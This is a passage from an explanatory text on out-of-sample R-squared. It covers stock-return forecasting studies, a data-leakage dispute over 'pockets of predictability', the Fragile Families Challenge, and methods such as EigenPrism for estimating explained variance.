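| Treasury bill rate | 1.79 | 0.037 | 0.138 |
| Long-term yield | 1.68 | 0.046 | 0.173 |

Only two of the eight remain significant once the test accounts for the search. The dividend yield differs from the dividend-price ratio only in using last month's price instead of this month's, yet their corrected p-values are far apart. A fall in prices lowers this month's return and raises the dividend-price ratio at the same time, which makes high statistics more common by chance. The 5% threshold for the maximum is 2.76 for the dividend-price ratio, compared with 2.28 for the dividend yield.

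One lucky date has less effect on the mean, and four predictors passed that test at the 5% level: the first three in the table and the equity share in new issues, the only sentiment measure with any success. Kolev and Karapandza also built a joint test of all 21 predictors, which rejected the hypothesis that none of them has any value. That is better evidence than any single row of the table. But earlier researchers had picked many of these variables because they worked on much of the same data, and a joint test corrects only for the predictors it includes.

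Forecasters who use a rolling window also have to choose its length. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list the lengths used in well-known studies of exchange rates, which include 93, 120 and 216 months. These studies usually report results for only one length. Rossi and Inoue's tests use the largest or the average statistic over all window lengths from 15% to 85% of the sample, with critical values that account for the search over lengths.

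Rossi and Inoue worry as much about missing real predictability as about false positives. If the relation between predictor and outcome changes over time, a short window may reveal predictability that a long one averages away. When they applied their tests to exchange rates, they found stronger evidence for the economic models than a single window had provided.

But their critical values seem unreliable for stock returns. Kolev and Karapandza simulated 1,200 months of data with a predictor resembling the dividend-price ratio. Tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 9.8% of the time with the average and 13.3% with the maximum. Kolev and Karapandza instead simulate the search on artificial data in which the predictor is as persistent as the real one, which is slower but safer.

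### The "pockets of predictability" dispute

Leakage, the use of information that a forecaster would not have had at the time, can seriously inflate an out-of-sample R-squared with one line of code, whereas selection needs many attempts. Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann argued in *Pockets of Predictability* (2023) that stock returns are unpredictable most of the time but quite predictable in short stretches, which they called pockets. They explained the pockets with a model in which investors are slow to update their beliefs about companies' future cash flows.

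They first forecast each day's market return from a predictor such as the Treasury bill rate, using a regression that gave recent days more weight. Then they compared the squared errors of these forecasts with those from using the past average return, and fitted a local trend to the difference. When the fitted value was positive, they counted the day as part of a pocket, and an investor should use the regression. On other days the investor should use the average.

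The first step was correct, but in the second, the code used errors from after each day as well as before it. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, explain that an early version of the project used weights on both sides of each date, and that they later compiled this old function by mistake under a name suggesting that it used only past data.

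This kind of leak can make useless forecasts look good. Suppose useless monthly forecasts have a variance of 1% of the outcome's, and a year counts as a pocket if the forecasts beat the average in that same year. About 43% of years will be pockets, and R²_OOS inside them will be about 4%, when it would be −1% without the leak. The code in the pockets study was less extreme because it smoothed the errors over a longer period, but it favoured the forecasts in the same way.

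The five researchers named in the comment's title found the error when they tried to replicate the study. With backward-looking weights, many more pockets appeared, some lasting a single day. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of predictability then became notably weaker and often disappeared. *International Research with Bremen Participants Debunks Stock Market Myths*, a press release from the University of Bremen, which employs two of the replicators, describes the remaining pockets as far too unreliable for investment decisions. In a master's thesis, *Daily Returns Predictability*, Messore (2025) reran the analysis on data up to 2024 and found the same pattern, with a few long, strong pockets when the leak was present and more numerous, shorter and weaker ones when it was removed.

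Farmer and colleagues reply that the error affects only whether investors could have found the pockets in time, not whether pockets exist. They compare this with the finding that returns are more predictable in recessions, which is interesting even though nobody knows a recession's dates until months later. The analogy is weak because economists date recessions from output and employment, whereas the faulty code dated pockets partly from the forecasts' later success, which would produce apparent pockets even if none existed. Farmer and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying they do not want to push the comparison too far.

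Their more substantial reply is a corrected method. It shrinks each forecast to at most a third of its size before looking for pockets, and limits the most extreme forecasts. It also drops the trend from the second step and excludes pockets shorter than 21 trading days. Inside the new pockets, the Clark–West statistic was 2.29 for the Treasury bill rate and 1.85 for the term spread, but only 1.39 for the variance of recent returns and 1.25 for the dividend-price ratio. Outside the pockets, all four statistics were negative. A portfolio that combined the four forecasts had an alpha (the return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain) of 4.51% a year.

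This version has no leak in the forecasts or the pockets, but it includes several choices made after the original result had failed. In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) identified nine such choices and ran all 19,440 combinations of the alternatives they considered reasonable. Most combinations did not beat the past average at the 5% level. The published version was in the top 1% of all variants for four of the nine forecasting methods.

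Changing one choice at a time often weakened the result. Putting the trend back, as in the original study, cut the combined portfolio's alpha from 4.51% to 1.65%, although Farmer and colleagues had called the trend unimportant to their results. Shrinking toward the past average instead of zero cut the alpha to 1.05%. According to Cakici and colleagues, an earlier draft of the reply had used the past average. Removing the minimum length for a pocket lowered the alpha by only 0.3 percentage points, but the Clark–West statistic was no longer significant.

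The 19,440 variants are not independent tests, and some are less sensible than others, so the share that fail is not the probability that the finding is false. Farmer and colleagues had also varied the window lengths and the amount of shrinkage, and most of their results held up. But after 1990 the variants' typical alpha was close to zero, while the published version's was still 4.85% before trading costs. One would expect such a gap if the published version's choices suited this particular history. The dispute began over leakage but is now about selection, which is harder to settle without new data.

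Cakici and colleagues also found a leak in the trading rule, which scales the portfolio's investments by a number computed from the whole sample, including years the investor has not yet seen. They consider this leak less serious because it does not affect the forecasts.

### Data that arrived later

Economic statistics can let later information into a forecast even when the code has no errors. Agencies publish quarterly output weeks after the quarter ends and revise it for years, so a study that uses today's figures to simulate a forecast made in 1985 relies on numbers that nobody had then. Kolev and Karapandza lag inflation by two months instead of one because each month's price index comes out the following month. A lag corrects for late publication but not for revisions. To account for those, researchers need archived copies of the data as they stood on each date.

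The choice of predictor can also leak later information into the test. If a researcher discovers in 1990 that some variable has tracked stock returns since 1950, a test that starts forecasting in 1970 is out of sample only for the coefficients, because nobody in 1970 had a reason to pick that variable over hundreds of others. Only the years after the discovery are free of this advantage, and for most predictors there are few such years.

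### Overlapping outcomes

A researcher who forecasts twelve-month returns every month gets 409 outcomes from 420 months of data, and each shares eleven months with the next. If the forecasts also change slowly, the gains in successive months are nearly the same, and the evaluation sample holds little more information than 35 separate years would.

If the variance of the forecasts is 5% of the outcome's, the standard error of R²_OOS would be 2.2 percentage points with 409 independent outcomes and 7.6 points with 35. An R²_OOS of 8% that appears to be more than three standard errors above zero using the first figure is therefore only about one standard error above zero using the second.

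Longer horizons also raise the R-squared itself without adding evidence. If a predictor hardly changes within a year, its effect on returns adds up month after month while much of the noise cancels, so a population R-squared of 0.5% for monthly returns becomes nearly 6% for annual ones. But there are only a twelfth as many separate outcomes, so the expected test statistic, √(vm)/2, stays at about 0.7.

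*Do Cross-Sectional Predictors Contain Systematic Information* includes an in-sample test of whether variables known to predict differences in returns between individual stocks also predict the market's return. For returns one month ahead, 12% of the previously studied predictors were significant at the 10% level and 2% at the 1% level, hardly more than expected by chance. For returns one year ahead, the figures were 20% and 8%. Some of that increase may be real, but significance tests are also less reliable when return periods overlap.

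Overlapping returns can also cause leakage. At the end of December 2000, a forecaster of twelve-month returns has seen complete outcomes only for predictor values up to December 1999. Training on the predictor values from January to November 2000 would require returns that run into 2001. With a time split, the forecaster can avoid this by leaving those eleven months out of the training sample. Random cross-validation is much worse because it puts nearly identical outcomes in both the training and test folds, so a flexible model can score well by matching test observations to nearby months in the training folds.

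### A few extreme months

Squaring the errors gives the largest outcomes most of the influence. In Kolev and Karapandza's 1,020 months of data, stock returns in excess of safe assets averaged 0.6% a month with a standard deviation of 5.6%, but the best month was +41.6% and the worst −28.8%. Those two months together account for about 8% of the total squared variation around the mean.

Suppose a model's forecast was three percentage points above the average in the best month and equal to the average in every other month. That one forecast would raise R²_OOS over the full period by 0.7 points, about as much as picking the best of 20 useless forecasts. Both extreme months fell in the early 1930s, so moving the start of the evaluation sample from 1930 to 1934 removes them. This is probably part of why the split date matters so much.

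An extreme month can also ruin a score, as one did for the variance risk premium in Guo and Wachter's data. Researchers can check whether a few months drive the score by plotting the running total of the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's. A predictor that works steadily gives a line that climbs throughout, while a lucky one gives a flat or falling line with one or two jumps. Researchers can also recompute R²_OOS without the few months that contributed most to it. The result is too low as an estimate because it excludes the model's best months. But if removing two months out of 420 turns a positive score negative, the original score is very weak evidence of how the model performed in the other 418.

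## What has it shown for stock returns and for life outcomes?

Most variables proposed as predictors of the stock market have an out-of-sample R-squared near or below zero. The best forecasts of how people's lives turn out have often reached only 0.05. Researchers in both fields still disagree about whether these outcomes are largely unpredictable or there is too little data to learn from.

### Thirty bad years for stock market forecasts

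In the 2008 version of their study, Goyal and Welch tested the variables that earlier papers had used to predict the return on American stocks over Treasury bills. They ran a separate regression for each variable, refitted it on an expanding window, and used the past average as the benchmark. The annual data go back as far as 1872, and in the main results the first forecast comes 20 years after a variable's data begin. The table shows six of the variables. Goyal and Welch adjust all the values downward for the number of estimated coefficients.

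| Predictor | In-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, all years | In-sample, 1976–2005 | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5% | −2.1% | −4.8% | −15.1% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1% | −1.8% | −2.1% | −6.0% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −1.7% | −12.4% | −29.3% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.6% | −1.8% | −8.1% | −18.0% |
| Net share issues | 8.2% | −5.1% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
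| Equity share in new issues | 9.2% | 2.0% | −10.4% | −15.3% |

The in-sample values for 1976–2005 can be negative because the regression was fitted to all the years but scored only on the last thirty. Only the equity share in new issues predicted returns significantly better out of sample than the past average did, and its success came from the recession of 1973 to 1975 that followed the first oil crisis. About half of the investment ratio's success came from the same years.

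A regression on nearly all the variables at once had an in-sample R-squared of 13.8% and an out-of-sample R-squared of −139%. A variable that measures consumption relative to wealth and income had an out-of-sample R-squared of 16.8%, but the coefficients used to construct it were estimated from the whole sample. When Goyal and Welch estimated those coefficients from past data only, the out-of-sample R-squared fell to −4.3%.

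They concluded that most of the relations were unstable or even spurious, and that the regressions would not have helped an investor time the market.

### Restricting the forecasts

Campbell and Thompson replied in the same journal that an investor would not have used these regressions so mechanically. In the early 1930s, for example, the earnings-price ratio was very high, which should have meant that stocks were cheap and future returns would be high. The slope estimated from the data up to then happened to be negative, so the regression predicted that stocks would do worse than Treasury bills. An investor would probably have ignored the slope.

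They therefore imposed two restrictions. If the estimated slope had the wrong sign, they used the past average as the forecast. If the forecast return over Treasury bills was negative, they replaced it with zero. For monthly returns, these restrictions raised the number of predictors with a positive R²_OOS from five to eight, out of 12.

| Predictor | No restrictions | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|
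| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.08% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43% | 0.00% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.55% |
| Long-term yield | −0.19% | 0.20% |
| Default spread | −0.19% | −0.19% |
| Consumption-wealth ratio | −1.36% | 0.27% |

The sign restriction involves some hindsight. Campbell and Thompson describe the right sign as the theoretically expected one "estimated over the full sample". An investor in 1930 might well have expected the opposite sign for a variable like inflation.

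Theory can also supply the size of the slope. If a company's dividends grow at a constant rate, the return on its shares is the dividend yield plus that growth rate. Growth comes from reinvested profit, so

expected return = dividends/price + (1 − dividends/earnings) × return on equity

Campbell and Thompson put current prices and historical averages of the other quantities into this formula and used the result as the forecast, without running a regression. Across 11 versions of the valuation ratios, these forecasts had a monthly R²_OOS between 0.24% and 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% for regressions on the same ratios.

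Goyal and Welch tried the sign restrictions on 18 predictors of monthly returns and found less benefit. Ten predictors that had negative scores without the restrictions still had negative scores with them. The restrictions also changed the forecasts drastically. Without them, the regression on the dividend yield gave a negative forecast in 54% of months.

Ruling out negative forecasts may improve predictions for a purely statistical reason. Guo and Wachter, using 46 predictors, also tried capping forecasts at twice the past average, a limit with no basis in economic theory. The cap raised the median R²_OOS from −0.25% to −0.09%, almost as much as ruling out negative forecasts, which raised it to −0.06%. Using both restrictions raised it to −0.01%. Extreme forecasts in either direction seem to come more from estimation error than from the predictor.

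### Averaging the forecasts

Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, proposed averaging the forecasts from many one-predictor regressions. They reported that the combined forecast beat the historical average consistently over time, although the individual forecasts did not.

Averaging always helps in one sense. For N forecasts f₁ to f_N with mean f̄,

(y − f̄)² = average of (y − f_i)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

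so the R²_OOS of the average forecast is the average of the separate scores plus a bonus for how much the forecasts disagree. Whether the total is positive depends on the predictors. Suppose they are uncorrelated, each has a population R-squared of S, and each regression loses 1/t to estimation error. Then

expected R²_OOS of the average forecast ≈ 2S − (S + 1/t)/N

With Guo and Wachter's estimate of 0.14% for S and 500 months of training data, the expected R²_OOS is −0.06% for one predictor and +0.26% for an average over 15 such predictors. If the predictors are useless, S is zero and averaging can only make the expected R²_OOS less negative. Real predictors overlap, so their forecasts are more alike, and averaging them improves R²_OOS by a smaller amount.

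Averaging 15 regressions also shrinks the estimates, since it divides each slope by 15. That is far too much if all 15 predictors are genuine and uncorrelated, because together they would have a population R-squared of 2.1%. But it is much safer than estimating 15 slopes in one regression.

Rapach and colleagues attribute the failure of individual regressions to instability and to uncertainty about which model is right. The calculation above assumes perfectly stable relations, so the success of averaging is not evidence of instability.

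### What 46 predictors should score

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with 29 newer variables and 17 of the original ones, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample, leaving at most nine or ten of the 29.

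Guo and Wachter recomputed the results for the same 46 predictors with data that mostly run to November 2024. Only five had an in-sample t-statistic above 2, and 30 had a negative R²_OOS. The median R²_OOS was −0.25% and the mean was −0.62%. Excluding the variance risk premium, which had an extreme score, the mean was −0.20%.

Their explanation is that genuine predictors would produce much the same results. The predictors' average population R-squared of 0.14% comes from their in-sample t-statistics. The estimate for each predictor is (t² − 1)/n, or zero if that is negative. The average training sample is 500 months, so the 1/t rule, where t is the number of training months, subtracts 0.20 percentage points and leaves an expected R²_OOS of −0.06%.

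An out-of-sample R-squared measured over 900 months has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so scores between −0.8% and +0.7% are not unusual for a typical predictor. About three quarters of the 46 predictors fall in that range.

The 0.14% average is somewhat unreliable because replacing negative estimates with zero biases it upward. With samples of these lengths, 46 useless predictors would still average about 0.06%. Without that replacement, the t-statistics in Guo and Wachter's table give an average of roughly 0.10%. The estimate is zero for 25 of the 46 predictors, while two measures of consumption growth and the investment-to-capital ratio together supply about 60% of the total. A lower average strengthens the argument that negative scores should be expected, but it weakens the claim that most of the predictors are genuine.

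Guo and Wachter's simulations show that the average R²_OOS can do little to distinguish genuine predictors from useless ones. They simulated histories in which all 46 predictors were useless, as well as the histories described earlier, in which all 46 were genuine. The percentiles below are for the average R²_OOS across the 46 predictors, with simulated series as long as the real ones.

| Simulated predictors | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
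|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | −0.57% | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Genuine | −0.68% | −0.22% | 0.97% |

A clearly positive average would have been good evidence of predictability, but a negative one is compatible with both useless and genuine predictors. The actual average of −0.62% is slightly below the range for useless predictors and just inside the range for genuine ones. This is no reason to favor the view that the predictors are genuine, because so much of the average comes from one predictor.

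### Too little data, or a relation that ended?

A negative score can result from estimation error, but also from a real relation between a predictor and returns that later disappeared, perhaps because investors read about it and traded on it. One predictor's R²_OOS can hardly distinguish these two causes. Suppose a predictor has a population R-squared of 0.14% and the forecaster has 1,000 months of training data. If the relation continues, the expected R²_OOS is 0.04%. If it ends, the forecasts become pure noise with a variance equal to 0.24% of the outcome's, and the expected R²_OOS is −0.24%. The difference is 0.28 percentage points, while the standard error over the next 35 years is 0.48 percentage points. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 400 years of new data.

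Goyal and Welch looked instead at when the predictors failed. With an expanding window, estimation error should hurt most at the start and fade as data accumulate, but their predictors did well early and badly late. By 1976, the regression on the dividend-price ratio had over a century of annual data, so by the 1/t rule, estimation error should have lowered its R²_OOS by about one percentage point. Its actual R²_OOS over the next thirty years was −15.1%.

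That is a good argument that estimation error isn't the whole explanation, but thirty annual returns are also very noisy. If a stable relation had a true R-squared of 6.6%, the in-sample value for the investment-to-capital ratio, its out-of-sample R-squared over thirty years would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The −8.1% in the table is therefore between one and two standard errors below its expected value. The other predictors also failed, but they were tested on the same thirty returns, so their failures add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

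Goyal and Welch also simulated a stable relation between the book-to-market ratio and returns. Among simulated samples in which the in-sample test was significant, the out-of-sample test was also significant in 67%, and the regression beat the past average in 78%. They report that the regression did not do as badly in any of these samples as it did in the real data, where its typical error was 0.01 percentage points a year larger than the past average's. That is hard to believe, because the regression would have to have lost by less than 0.01 percentage points in every one of the remaining 22%.

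Forecasts with fixed slopes contain no error from estimating a slope, so they allow a cleaner comparison across periods. Campbell and Thompson's forecast from the smoothed earnings-price ratio, with its slope fixed at one, had a monthly R²_OOS of 1.33% from 1927 to 1956, 0.51% from 1956 to 1980 and 0.01% from 1980 to 2005. Estimation error can't explain this decline, but chance could. If the variance of these forecasts was 0.5% of the variance of returns, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

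Another test is whether the slope stays the same over time. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov look for similar coefficients in the two halves of the sample. This test also has limited power when predictors are weak. If a stable relation has an expected t-statistic of 2 over the full sample, the estimated slope will have the wrong sign in at least one half about 15% of the time.

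The strongest evidence comes from pooling the predictors. Guo and Wachter measured the risk-adjusted returns on trading rules that use only the direction of each predictor's past relation with stock returns, which avoids most of the loss of accuracy from estimating a slope. They compared these returns before, during and after the original study's sample period.

| Period | Monthly return, all predictors | Monthly return, predictors explained by risk |
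|---|---|---|
| Before the original sample | 0.32% | 0.42% |
| Original sample | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| After the original sample | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The rules did at least as well in the earlier years, although only variables with data from long before the original study could contribute. If researchers had merely found chance patterns, the rules should have failed in those years too. The later return for all predictors has a 95% interval of roughly −0.08% to 0.09%, so it is clearly lower than before. Estimation error cannot explain this drop, because the later rules were estimated from more past data.

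Guo and Wachter conclude that investors traded the predictability away after publication. This explanation is harder to apply to the risk-based predictors, because a reward for bearing risk should not vanish when people learn of it. Guo and Wachter suggest that the risk explanations may be wrong, or that investors who do not mind those risks took over the trade.

Publication may not be the cause. A general decline in predictability from the years before the original samples to the years after them would produce the same table. Comparing published and not yet published predictors in the same years would help to separate the two explanations. It would also help to look separately at the years between the end of a study's sample and its publication, when few investors could have known about the result.

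Estimation error alone can therefore explain why a typical score over the whole history is slightly negative, but not why the trading rules stopped working. The rules' failure matters more for someone deciding whether to use a published predictor today.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Stock market forecasters have a long history of data but few predictors, while social scientists who study people's lives often have thousands of survey answers about only a few thousand people.

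The best-known test of such data is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used a study that has followed children born in large American cities around the year 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

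- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the family's material hardship
- whether the family suffered an eviction
- whether the main caregiver lost a job
- whether the main caregiver took part in job training

The 160 teams, many of which used machine-learning methods, could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept three eighths of the families for the final evaluation and scored the predictions with the usual formula, using the training mean as the benchmark forecast.

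The best R²_OOS was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. These figures are, if anything, slightly too high, because the organisers used the same families to pick the best submissions and to score them.

The organisers also fitted a simple regression with four predictors. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome itself at age nine, or something close to it. The best submissions predicted only slightly better than this regression. With so few coefficients and about 2,100 training families, estimation error lowers the regression's score by only around half a percentage point, so the score is close to what is achievable with those four variables. It is still unclear how much information the other 12,938 variables contain.

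### Few families or little to find?

Tipton uses the Challenge as an example of how hard it is to tell whether the outcome, the predictors, the method or the sample is to blame for poor predictions. A rough calculation shows how much the sample could matter. Suppose p uncorrelated predictors share the signal evenly, and a team uses ridge regression with the best possible penalty. In large samples,

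R²_OOS ≈ (R²_pop)² / [R²_pop + (p/n) × (1 − R²_OOS)]

Solving this for the population R-squared, with 2,121 training families, gives the following values.

| Number of predictors | R²_pop behind a score of 0.05 | R²_pop behind a score of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Survey answers overlap a great deal, so the 12,942 variables are equivalent to far fewer uncorrelated ones, though it is not clear how many. If a handful of variables carried most of the signal, a method that selects variables would find them, and the true values would be near the top row. But if the signal is spread over thousands of small effects, we can infer very little about the limit from a score of 0.05.

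Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams tended to predict well for the same families and badly for the same others. A better algorithm would therefore probably not have helped much. Too little data could still explain the errors, because all the teams learned from the same families and lacked the same information.

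Low scores are also normal for rare yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 6% of families suffer an eviction, and the predictors identify a tenth of families whose risk is 20%, while everyone else's is about 4.4%. The population R-squared is only 0.04, even though one group has more than four times the risk of the other. A score of 0.05 is therefore less of a failure for eviction than for grit.

In a follow-up published in 2024, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out what the forecasts had missed. They divide the error into noise and estimation error, the same two parts as in the algebra for a fitted model. The noise, which no forecaster could remove, includes the effects of events after age nine, circumstances the survey never asked about and poor measurement. The estimation error comes partly from having too few families. They conclude that researchers should expect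 many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

The interviews make it plausible that important causes were missing from the data, but they cannot show how large each part of the error is. Forty families are too few for that, and people who know how things turned out can nearly always find an event that seems to explain it. The part of the error that no forecaster could remove also depends on the survey, because a questionnaire at age 14 would turn some of the unpredictable events into predictors.

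Errors in measuring the outcome also lower the highest possible score. The teenagers reported their own grades. If a fifth of the variation in those reports were random error, someone who knew every true grade would score only 0.8, and a score of 0.20 on the reported grades would correspond to 0.25 on the true grades.

Larger datasets are one way to learn more. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on Danish population registers, which record jobs, incomes and diagnoses for millions of people. The network predicted deaths over the following four years better than simpler models did. This result does not show how much the Challenge teams would have gained from more families, because death is a different outcome, the registers hold different information, and the study's accuracy measures do not convert directly into an R²_OOS.

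Even a favourable result can be hard to interpret. In the original smartphone study, Stachl and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 to 0.40 between predicted and actual personality, which they judged against typical effect sizes in personality psychology. Tipton objects that this comparison doesn't account for how much of a relation a study of 624 people can recover.

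## How can the population R-squared be estimated when forecasts are poor?

Good forecasts require roughly correct values for all the important coefficients. To estimate how much of the variation the predictors explain, a researcher only needs the total strength of their effects. Errors in individual coefficients largely average out when the effects are added up. A sample can therefore be far too small for good forecasts but large enough for a useful estimate of the population R-squared.

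Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated predictors contribute equally to a population R-squared of 0.20, and the outcome and predictors all have variance 1. Each true slope is 0.014. With 1,000 cases, regressing the outcome on one predictor at a time gives each slope a standard error of 0.032, so about a third of the estimates have the wrong sign. Even ridge regression with the best penalty would have an expected R²_OOS of only 0.03.

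The squares of the 1,000 estimated slopes, however, should add up to about 1.2. If the predictors were useless, estimation error alone would bring the sum to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. The difference, 0.20, is the population R-squared. The error total combines 1,000 separate errors, so it varies little from sample to sample, and the estimate of R-squared has a standard error of about 0.05.

### More cases than predictors

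When n is well above p, adjusted R-squared (Wherry's formula) is enough:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²_in) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

When a least-squares fit has p slopes and an intercept, its squared errors in the training sample sum to (n − p − 1)σ_e² on average. Dividing the sum by n − p − 1 therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, no matter how inaccurate the individual slopes are. Similarly, dividing the sum of the outcomes' squared distances from their mean by n − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the total variance. In the earlier example of 100 people and 10 predictors that explain 20% of the variation, adjusted R² has a standard error of about 0.08, so an estimate from a single sample is still imprecise.

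Adjusted R² becomes less reliable as the number of predictors approaches the number of cases, because the residuals then carry little information about the noise. In *Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models*, Dicker (2012) simulated 500 cases with a noise variance of 1. The standard error of the estimated noise variance rose from 0.09 with 250 predictors to 0.19 with 450. Once the model can fit every training outcome exactly, the residuals are all zero and the formula can't estimate the noise variance.

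With one predictor, adjusted R² equals (t² − 1)/(t² + n − 2), where t is the slope's t-statistic. For weak predictors this is almost the same as (t² − 1)/n, which Guo and Wachter used for their 46 stock market predictors. If a predictor has no predictive power, t² averages about 1. Predictive power raises that average by roughly n × R²_pop, so (t² − 1)/n estimates R²_pop. Guo and Wachter call the estimate crude, and it is also very noisy. A t-statistic of 2 from 900 months gives an estimate of 0.33%, with a 95% interval from about zero to 1.7%.

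The same t-statistic suggests how far to shrink the slope before forecasting. Putting the estimate into Guo and Wachter's formula for the best multiplier gives (t² − 1)/t², or 0.75 for a t-statistic of 2. If t is below 1, they set the multiplier to zero.

Adjusted R² does not correct for a search through many candidate predictors, because its formula counts only those the researcher kept. For the best of the biologist's 1,000 useless gene measurements, adjusted R² would be about 0.1.

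Li (2026), in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*, extends adjusted R² to models such as logistic regression by replacing squared errors with a measure based on the probability the model assigned to the observed outcomes. One version estimates the population value, and for least squares it equals adjusted R². A predictive version applies the factor (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) twice, to allow for estimation error in new cases as well. In the example with 100 people, the two versions give 0.20 and 0.11, and the second agrees with the Lord–Nicholson formula. Reporting both would show readers how much of a low score comes from the sample size.

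Li also used it to show how much selecting predictors can affect the estimate. The data were 378 variables, including gut bacteria, from 328 people with or without Parkinson's disease. When Li chose and evaluated predictors on the same people, the estimated population R-squared was 81%, with about 20 significant predictors. When Li ordered the variables on 128 people and evaluated them on the other 200, the estimate was 34%, with four significant predictors. Some of the gap may be real, since 20 predictors can explain more than four. But in simulations where Li chose and evaluated predictors on the same data, 95% intervals contained the true value only 32% of the time once useless variables had entered the model.

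Li describes the 34% as an out-of-sample figure, although it comes from the population version of R-squared. It is probably still too high, because the 200 evaluation cases were also used to decide when to stop adding predictors.

### More predictors than cases

The calculation with 1,000 slopes is in essence Dicker's method, which still works when p is larger than n. Scale the outcome and the predictors to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let b_j be the average product of predictor j and the outcome. Then

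estimated R²_pop = (n × Σb_j² − p)/(n + 1)

Each n × b_j² is close to the squared t-statistic of a regression on predictor j alone. The formula therefore adds up t² − 1 over all the predictors, which makes it a many-predictor version of Guo and Wachter's rule. Replacing negative estimates with zero would distort the result more here than in their average of 46 predictors. In the example with 1,000 predictors, it would raise the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.65.

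Dicker proves that the estimate approaches the truth as n and p grow in proportion, in a setting where no method can recover the coefficients themselves. The variance formulas in the paper imply

standard error ≈ √[(2/n) × (p/n + 1 − (1 − R²_pop)²)]

For weak signals and many predictors, the standard error is roughly √(2p)/n, so the number of cases needed for a given precision grows with the square root of p. Good forecasts need n to grow in proportion to p when the signal is spread across many predictors. With 10,000 predictors and a population R-squared of 0.20, about 3,000 cases give a standard error of 0.05, but the best ridge forecasts from the same cases would have an R²_OOS of only about 0.01.

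This method makes strong assumptions about the predictors. The theory requires them to be normally distributed, with correlations that the researcher knows or can estimate accurately. Normality seems to matter little, since predictors that took only the values 1 and −1 gave nearly identical results in Dicker's simulations. But ignoring correlations can badly bias the estimate. If two predictors are copies of each other, both products contain the same effect, and the sum counts it twice. When Dicker ignored correlations among 1,000 predictors, the estimated signal variance averaged about 1.4 instead of 1.

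An adjusted version that does not require knowing the correlations came within about 6% of the correct value. However, it assumes that the true coefficients have no special relation to the pattern of correlations, and a researcher cannot check this assumption directly.

*A zero-estimator approach for estimating the signal level* (2023) explains that other methods avoid assumptions about the predictors' distribution by assuming sparsity, that is, that most coefficients are zero. This assumption is risky when nobody knows how the signal is distributed. In *EigenPrism*, Janson, Barber and Candès (2015) tested one such method, the scaled lasso, on 500 cases and 1,000 predictors. Its 95% intervals for the noise variance were reliable only when one coefficient was nonzero. With ten nonzero coefficients, the intervals contained the true value less than half as often as they should have.

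Their own method, EigenPrism, makes no assumption about the coefficients. It forms n weighted sums of the cases, chosen so that the predictors vary much more along some of them than along others. If λ measures this variation, the expected square of the corresponding weighted sum of outcomes is

λ × (signal variance) + (noise variance)

The noise contributes equally to every sum, while the signal contributes more where λ is larger. Plotting the squared sums against λ should therefore give a straight line whose slope is the signal variance and whose intercept is the noise variance. EigenPrism weights this regression to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible.

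With uncorrelated predictors and p far larger than n, all the values of λ are close to 1, so the points are too close together horizontally to fit a line. Janson and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method. With too few cases, no test can reliably tell pure noise from an outcome that is half signal. In simulations with normal, uncorrelated predictors, their 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Small correlations between predictors that the method did not account for had little effect, but larger ones made the intervals unreliable for some sets of coefficients.

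### Height as a test case

Genetics is one of the few fields where such estimates can be checked, because researchers estimated the signal in small samples and later collected far larger ones. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that genetic differences explain. It is a population R-squared if one counts only the effects of common variants (places where people's DNA often differs) and assumes that these effects add up. The fitted model is a polygenic score, which sums a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated slope.

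Geneticists usually estimate this heritability by measuring how much more alike people are in a trait when they share more variants, treating the true slopes as random draws. Janson and colleagues instead used EigenPrism on people born in northern Finland in 1966, with data on 328,934 variants. They estimated the heritability of height at 57.6% from 5,306 people, with a 95% interval from 46.0% to 69.1%. Their estimates were 20.9% (8.9% to 32.8%) for body mass index and 9.0% (0% to 21.5%) for insulin.

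If that many variants had been uncorrelated, the interval for height would have been about 30 points either side instead of 12. The actual interval is narrower because people inherit neighbouring variants together, so the data contain far fewer independent variants, roughly 50,000 judging from the interval's width.

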